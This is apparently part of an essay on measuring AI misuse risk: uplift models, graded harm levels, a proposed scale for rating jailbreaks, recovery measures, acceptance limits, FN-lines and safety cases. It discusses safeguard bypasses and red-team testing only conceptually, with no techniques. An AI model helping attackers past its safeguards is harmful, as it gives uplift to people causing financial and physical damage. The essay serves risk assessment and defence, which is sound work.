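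The correct formula can also give a negative result. If evasion takes long enough, the shifted curve falls below the curve for no AI, because the uplift model assumes that attackers keep trying to use the system. A real attacker could stop trying and continue without AI. The analyst can correct for this by using whichever curve is higher at each point in time.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, so the model leaves out any reduction in risk from a safeguard that deters attackers from trying at all. Another is that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. In practice, an attacker might never get past an obstacle without help, however long they spend.

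### A success curve for each level of harm

Using one figure for damage holds harm per success fixed, so it hides any change in severity. A graded version needs a separate curve and damage figure for each level:

Risk per year = *a* × (*h*₁ × average of *p*₁(*t*) + *h*₂ × average of *p*₂(*t*) + *h*₃ × average of *p*₃(*t*))

Here *p*₁(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* ends at exactly level 1, and the chances for the other levels are defined the same way.

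Unlike the safeguard that doubles the time for every request, another might take eight weeks to get past and add no time afterwards. Someone willing to spend 24 weeks would then have 16 weeks left to use the system freely. If 16 weeks with the unprotected system gives a 16% chance of success, this person would have the same chance.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Success with doubled time | Success with the eight-week barrier |
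|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| 24 weeks | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Average | | 2.2% | 2.2% |

With average damage of $50 million, both safeguards leave $22 million of expected harm a year. The results differ if attackers who spend 24 weeks cause level 2 losses averaging $100 million and everyone else causes level 1 losses averaging $1 million. Expected harm is then $20.2 million a year with doubled time and $32.1 million with the barrier. Subtracting the new baseline of $10.1 million shows that the system adds more than twice as much harm with the barrier as with doubled time.

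The barrier does worse because it stops impatient attackers but barely slows the patient ones, who cause the largest losses. A bypass that works for many requests could create this pattern, because an attacker only has to find it once. A red team that reported only the average time per request might miss the pattern.

The red team may also need a separate set of requests for each level of harm. If one obstacle prevents most level 3 losses, the time an attacker needs to get help with that obstacle matters more than the average time across a hundred requests. Testing every level separately would be expensive, so a developer could start with the obstacles that separate partial from decisive uplift.

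### Grades of help are not grades of harm

Clymer and colleagues also grade each answer from 0 to 1 instead of judging it yes or no. A 0 means the answer is no help, and a 1 means it is as helpful as the same system's answer without safeguards. This is better than counting refusals because a vague or incomplete answer gets a grade between 0 and 1.

The grade measures help rather than harm, though, so an answer graded 0.5 doesn't necessarily lead to half as much harm as one graded 1. If the missing half is the only part that would get the attacker past the main obstacle, the answer may add almost nothing to the harm. But if the attacker could easily have found that half elsewhere, the answer may be almost as dangerous as a complete one.

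The top of the scale is also relative. If the unprotected system gives a useless answer to a request, an equally useless answer from the safeguarded system gets a 1. An analyst should therefore use the grades to estimate the probabilities of no, partial and decisive uplift, and take the losses from other parts of the tree.

The uplift model assumes that an attacker who gets past the safeguards receives help as good as the unprotected system would give. Some ways around a safeguard make a model's answers worse, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that this loss shrinks as models become more capable. They advise developers not to rely on the loss in a safety case.

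Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating the bypasses themselves. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the draft on 3 July. It has five bands, from informational to critical, and each should be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of task does it work for?
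- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find it?

The first question measures uplift against a current baseline. Anthropic's example is a bypass that lets a model find a famous software flaw. The bypass would have been serious in 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would provide no uplift today. The other three questions mainly concern how many people could use the bypass and for how many attacks, which affects volume.

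Adding the four scores mixes how much a bypass helps an attacker with how many attempts it allows. A bypass that scores 4 for uplift and a total of 1 on the other three questions gets the same sum as one that scores 1 for uplift and a total of 4 on the others. The first might give decisive uplift to a few attempts and the second a little uplift to many, so their effects on level 3 losses could be very different. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting assessors raise the final band, for example when a narrow bypass produces one extremely dangerous result. Publishing the four scores beside the band would help outside analysts put the bypass in the right place in a risk tree.

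### Limiting damage after an attack succeeds

Measures taken after an attack succeeds don't change the attack success rate, but they can prevent much of the harm. Banks can freeze stolen money, companies can restore systems from backups, and governments can prepare emergency services for a long outage.

A safeguard can reduce the harm from a fraud even after the fraud has succeeded. According to FBI figures, one scheme against domestic payment fraud handled 3,574 incidents in 2025 with losses of about $833 million, and banks froze about $507 million of that, or 61%. If victims eventually got all the frozen money back, their average loss would fall from about $233,000 to $91,000. However, some of the money may never return to the victims, and the scheme probably handles cases that people notice unusually quickly, so the share recovered across all payment fraud is likely to be lower.

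Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their example safety case but explain how the uplift model could include them. Faster recovery lowers the average damage per successful attempt, while better-protected infrastructure lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, with or without AI. In a graded model, faster recovery can also move an outcome to a lower level of harm.

In the running example, suppose better recovery plans turn half of all level 3 losses into level 2 losses, with or without AI. If the AI system has no safeguards, expected harm falls from $8.76 million to $5.64 million per attempt. The exceedance curve changes only at its top, because the chance of a level 3 loss halves while the chance of any loss stays at 18.4% and the chance of a loss of at least $10 million stays at 2.4%.

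Part of that $3.12 million saving would occur even if the AI system didn't exist, because baseline harm also falls, from $2.10 million to about $1.61 million. The harm due to AI falls by about $2.62 million. A developer that claimed the full $3.12 million as a reduction in AI risk would be including the reduced damage from ordinary cyberattacks. A government deciding whether to pay for the recovery plans should count the whole saving.

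Recovery plans save about $2.95 million per attempt with Safeguard A but only $0.98 million with Safeguard B, because B already prevents most level 3 losses. The plans are therefore especially valuable when a developer can't stop decisive uplift.

If faster recovery instead halved the average level 3 loss without moving any loss to a lower level, expected harm without safeguards would fall by $3.15 million per attempt, but the three exceedance probabilities would stay the same.

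Recovery also works better for some kinds of harm than for others. Banks can return money, and companies can rebuild damaged systems, but faster recovery can't help patients who died before a hospital's computers came back. A model with separate scales for deaths and money should estimate a safeguard's effect on each, since a safeguard that prevents most of the financial loss might prevent few of the deaths.

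## Setting limits and writing the safety case

After comparing safeguards, a developer still has to decide whether the remaining harm is low enough to release the AI system. The developer can set limits on expected harm, on how often losses reach each level, or on both. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to explain why the system stays within those limits.

### Three acceptance rules

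Suppose the developer in the running example is considering three rules to limit how much harm its AI system may add to the baseline each year. All the limits are invented.

- An expected-harm cap: no more than $200 million.
- Level caps: no more than 6 losses of any size, 0.7 losses of $10 million or more (seven in ten years) and 0.01 losses of $1 billion or more (one in a hundred years).
- Both the expected-harm cap and the level caps.

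The number of attempts stays at 100 a year, so multiplying an exceedance probability by 100 gives the expected number of losses. The values in the table exclude the baseline.

| | Any loss | $10 million or more | $1 billion or more | Added expected harm | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 6 | 0.7 | 0.01 | $200 million | |
| No safeguard | 7.4 | 1.4 | 0.053 | $666 million | None |
| Safeguard A | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.050 | $593 million | Any loss only |
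| Safeguard B | 5.7 | 0.59 | 0.0098 | $161 million | All |
| B, with 1.5% decisive uplift | 5.8 | 0.63 | 0.0122 | $189 million | All except the $1 billion cap |
| B, with a heavier tail | 5.7 | 0.59 | 0.0098 | $269 million | Level caps only |
| A and B together | 1.8 | 0.24 | 0.0063 | $88 million | All |

Safeguard B meets every limit if it leaves decisive uplift in 1% of attempts, as assumed so far. If the true figure is 1.5%, B still meets the expected-harm cap but allows too many level 3 losses. If the figure is 1% but level 3 losses average $21 billion instead of $10 billion, B still meets the level caps because the number of losses stays the same, but its added expected harm is too high.

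With the original averages, the expected-harm cap adds nothing to the level caps, because a system exactly at all three level caps would add $174 million a year in expected harm, which is below the $200 million cap. The expected-harm cap matters only if losses within a level are larger than the analyst assumed. It is still worth keeping, because level 3 has no upper limit.

Annual limits also account for volume uplift. If Safeguard B's system attracted 50 extra attempts a year, the risk per attempt would stay the same, but the number of added level 3 losses would double to about 0.02 a year.

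The choice of rule also matters for published estimates. Anterola and colleagues estimate average losses of $67.9 billion a year from a publicly available model, far above their reference level of $1 billion. To get below that level, restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release allows. But public release would easily meet a cap of one added billion-dollar attack in a hundred years, because the estimate implies only about one such attack in 380 years.

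### Frequency-consequence limits in industry

Safety regulators have long used level caps for industrial accidents. They plot an FN curve, which shows the frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people, and check whether it stays below a limit line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the usual formula:

*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* ÷ *N*^α

Here *C* is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α is the steepness of the line. If α is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. If α is 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, which is stricter on large accidents. The Dutch criterion for industrial sites has an α of 2 and a *C* of one in 1,000 a year. The limit is therefore one in 100,000 a year for accidents with 10 or more deaths, and one in 10 million a year for 100 or more.

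The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch formula is 500 times stricter, allowing such an accident only once in 2.5 million years. HSE based its figure on the industrial sites at Canvey Island, whose risks ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which acceptable frequencies for accidents with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Established industrial limits vary too much for an AI developer to simply copy one.

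Regulators also apply these lines flexibly. HSE calls its criteria guidelines and warns that they may not suit very different risks. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks. Dutch authorities must justify a risk even if it is below the line.

The steepness of the line can determine which safeguards meet the cap. Suppose the developer in the running example keeps the cap of 0.7 losses of $10 million or more a year and uses a line to set the $1 billion cap. With an α of 1, the $1 billion cap is 0.007 a year, which the two safeguards meet together but B does not meet alone. With an α of 2, it is 0.00007 a year, and no option in the table meets it.

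Risk aversion is one argument for a steep line. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that *N* deaths harm society at least *N* times as much as one death. A small chance of a catastrophe is then at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives, and is unacceptable if that certain loss would be. On this view, low expected harm is necessary but may not be enough.

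*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Under a limit line, whether a system passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the limit. In the running example, a system exactly at all three level caps would add $174 million a year in expected losses, and one that caused only level 3 losses, at a rate of 0.01 a year, would add $100 million, yet both would count as just tolerable.

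*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example of the inconsistency. One system kills 10 people once every 10 years on average, and another kills 100 people once every 100 years. If the limit on accidents with *N* or more deaths is 1/*N* a year, each system is exactly at its limit. Their combined limit is 2/*N*, which allows 0.2 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, but together they cause only 0.11, or 55% of the limit.

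This could even allow two systems that each exceed their own limit to pass when assessed together. If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would exceed its own limit by half, but together they would reach only about 83% of the combined limit. A developer could exploit this by assessing two risky AI models together.

Evans and Verlander prefer to minimize average harm, which avoids the inconsistency because the expected harms of two systems add up. An average can also give extra weight to large accidents. TU Delft describes a Dutch proposal to limit the expected number of deaths a year plus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies. Its example compares a 1% chance of one death with a 0.01% chance of 100 deaths and gives both a standard deviation of about 0.1. This appears to be a mistake, since the second should be about 1.0, which would make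 its score about ten times as high as the first. But this measure wouldn't work in the running example, because the assumed tail has an infinite standard deviation.

Combining a fixed ceiling on risk with cost-benefit weighing seems the best default for misuse. HSE points out that cost-benefit weighing alone puts no upper limit on risk, while a fixed ceiling alone can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Its own framework uses both. A risk above the ceiling is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits, and even below the ceiling companies must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

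### One safety claim for each level

Clymer and colleagues build their example safety case around one top claim, that an AI assistant doesn't increase a certain class of risk above a threshold *T*. They define the risk as expected harm, so *T* is an expected-harm cap. The main supporting claims are:

- The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one modelled route.
- Tests of the safeguards give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead, and that estimate is below *T*.
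- The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place or improve.

The developer tests the safeguards before release, keeps testing them afterwards, and improves them or restricts access if the forecast approaches *T*. Clymer and colleagues chose one month as a placeholder, but also checked it with a simulation in which every safeguard suddenly failed. The risk took three months to exceed *T* because novices needed time to complete their attempts.

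If Safeguard B left decisive uplift in 1.5% of attempts, it would allow too many level 3 losses, but a claim about *T* alone wouldn't show this. The developer can instead write a claim for each level and keep the expected-harm claim as well. The table does this for Safeguards A and B together.

| The AI system adds no more than | Main evidence | Key assumption | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|
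| 6 losses of any size a year | Tests on a broad set of requests, and records of small losses | Partial uplift only doubles the chance of a loss | Partial uplift in 45% of tests (the cap fails at 52%) |
| 0.7 losses of $10 million or more | Tests on requests for help with the main obstacle | Decisive uplift gives a 10.5% chance of such a loss | Decisive uplift in 5% of tests (the cap fails at 6.5%) |
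| 0.01 losses of $1 billion or more | Tests by skilled red teams, and studies of how losses spread between companies | Decisive uplift gives a 0.5% chance of such a loss | Decisive uplift in 1.5% of tests (the cap fails at 1.8%) |
| $200 million of expected harm | All of the above, plus data on the largest losses | Level 3 losses average $10 billion | Estimated average reaches $25 billion (the cap fails at $28 billion) |

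Each trigger is set below the point where its cap fails, to leave time for a response. The four claims can share evidence about the number of attempts, other routes to harm and whether the safeguards are still working, but they also share any weakness in that evidence. If the red team misses a bypass that real attackers find, all four claims could fail at once. A rise in attempts would also weaken all four, and the $1 billion cap would fail first, at about 123 attempts a year.

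The level 3 claim needs more testing. If tests are independent and resemble real attempts, 45 in a row without decisive uplift give 95% confidence that its rate is below 6.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1.8% takes about 170 such tests.

It also needs different testers. Clymer and colleagues require red team members to be more competent, on average, than novice attackers. That isn't enough if skilled groups cause most level 3 losses.

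The developer may also have to respond faster. Responding within a month could be fast enough against novices who need several months, but not against a group that could use a new bypass within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem. For level 3, a developer might need to restrict access automatically as soon as it confirms a serious bypass.

### Should risk estimates decide releases?

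Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds such as the developers' tiers. They recommend that companies first set risk thresholds, then use risk models to work out which capabilities would push risk past them, and then rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. In the running example, the developer would work back from the $1 billion cap to a decisive uplift rate of 1.8%, then look for a test score that indicates that rate.

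Their main reason is that capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. Risk is hard to estimate because little data exists on past incidents and the relevant knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about attackers and society's weak points.

However, capability thresholds set without a risk threshold may allow much more risk in one area than another. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies seemed to focus on whether a capability could cause great harm rather than how likely that harm was. This focus can make a threshold too strict.

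They want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to commission further outside tests. A company could also leave a capability threshold unchanged despite a high risk estimate if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This flexibility is reasonable given the uncertainty, but it lets a company dismiss any estimate it dislikes. Requiring the company to publish its reasons would make that harder.

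Later work mostly keeps this division of labour, but disagrees about how far to trust the estimates:

- Raman and colleagues reply that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds.
- Murray and colleagues object that capability thresholds can't show how much a safeguard reduces risk. They consider expected harm a more concrete basis for agreement.
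- *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that capability thresholds remain the most common acceptance criteria and are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal.
- Anterola and colleagues follow Koessler and colleagues in using expected harm to help set thresholds and not as a release rule.

The weight given to an estimate should depend partly on how far it is from the limit. An estimate 68 times the limit, like the one from Anterola and colleagues, is a reason to withhold public access unless someone can identify a very large error. An estimate 20% over the limit is mainly a reason to collect better evidence.

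### When a yes-or-no limit is useful

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of rising cyber thresholds, the lowest of which is deliberately binary. A model reaches it if it fully completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, at a rate distinguishable from zero. The developer must then add stronger safeguards. Evaluators fix the test setup, the 100-million-token limit and the number of runs in advance. Higher thresholds cover finding software flaws without human help and carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets.

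They give three reasons for choosing any completion over a set percentage. No model before 2026 had completed the network, so the first completion marked a real change. A developer can easily dispute a 5% threshold by asking why it isn't 4% or 6%, but whether a model has ever finished is harder to dispute. The first completions also came from models that OpenAI and AISI had independently identified as reaching a meaningful level of capability. The rung doesn't depend on the $67.9 billion estimate, so even a large revision to that figure wouldn't change it.

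A common binary limit could also make companies more consistent with one another. In April 2026, OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.5 because it reached the High tier, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview to cross. The proposed rung would have applied to both models.

But the rule depends on arbitrary numbers more than it appears to. To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. This condition changes nothing, because any single completion meets it. Even one success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

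The number of runs also acts as a hidden threshold. A model that completes the network 5% of the time has a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten runs and a 99% chance in a hundred. Evaluators who choose ten runs accept that they will often miss such a model, and they would have to justify that choice much as they would justify a percentage threshold.

The binary result also omits differences that matter once the rung is crossed. A model that finishes once in ten runs gets the same result as one that finishes every time. A rule based only on whether any decisive uplift remained would give the same result for all the safeguards in the running example, although added expected harm ranges from $88 million to $593 million.

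The higher rungs recover some of this information. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of AI agents that has found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They consider this enough to meet the discovery rung for open-source software, but not the rung for attacking well-defended targets.

A binary limit works best as a trigger that outsiders can check, such as one that requires a developer to report a model or begin a full risk assessment. Graded estimates are better for deciding which safeguards to add and who should have access.

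### False precision, workload and moving the cut points

Precise limits can mislead readers about how much analysts know. Safeguard B adds 0.0098 level 3 losses a year against a cap of 0.01, so two more attempts a year would make it fail. No one could estimate attempts that accurately. A developer could allow for this with a margin, for example by treating anything above 80% of a cap as a reason to reduce the risk further. B alone would then need more work, but A and B together would pass. Larger margins may be too cautious, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

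A risk assessment that avoids numbers still relies on the same judgments. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numerical estimates lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which a label such as "low risk" does not.

The workload is a more serious problem. One SaferAI model needed 50 estimates from each expert, and experts had to give them twice. Using three levels of harm would replace the single estimate of average damage with five estimates, two for severity shares and three for average losses. Experts would have to make four more estimates, or more than that if they repeat them for each level of AI capability. SaferAI reduces the work by using language models, but these give lower estimates of quantities than experts do, which makes them a poor basis for passing a system.

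Analysts can instead focus experts' time on the few estimates that matter most. In the running example without safeguards, level 3 losses after decisive uplift account for $5 million of the $8.76 million in expected harm per attempt. The estimates that deserve the most care are therefore the share of attempts with decisive uplift, the chance that such an attempt causes a level 3 loss, and the average size of that loss. Rougher estimates are enough for much of the rest.

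A developer could also move a cut point to make a system pass. Suppose B leaves decisive uplift in 1.5% of attempts and fails because it adds 0.0122 losses a year of $1 billion or more, above the cap of 0.01. If the developer raises the cut point to $2 billion but keeps the same cap, the count falls to about 0.0056 and B passes, although it is no safer.

Fixing and publishing the cut points before making any estimates would prevent this. A developer who later has a good reason to change them should report results under both versions. An expected-harm cap is another check, because moving a cut point doesn't change expected harm if the analyst recalculates the averages.

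Each limit should also reflect how much it covers. The US aerospace industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards. When it combined them, it set the new limit at 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90. A developer that splits one route to harm into three should likewise divide the limit among them, because giving each the full limit could triple the permitted risk.

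Fixed limits still leave an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators check the estimates, using outside assessors, and asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack. Separate assessors would find it harder to steer the final result, but someone still has to account for causes that affect several steps at once.
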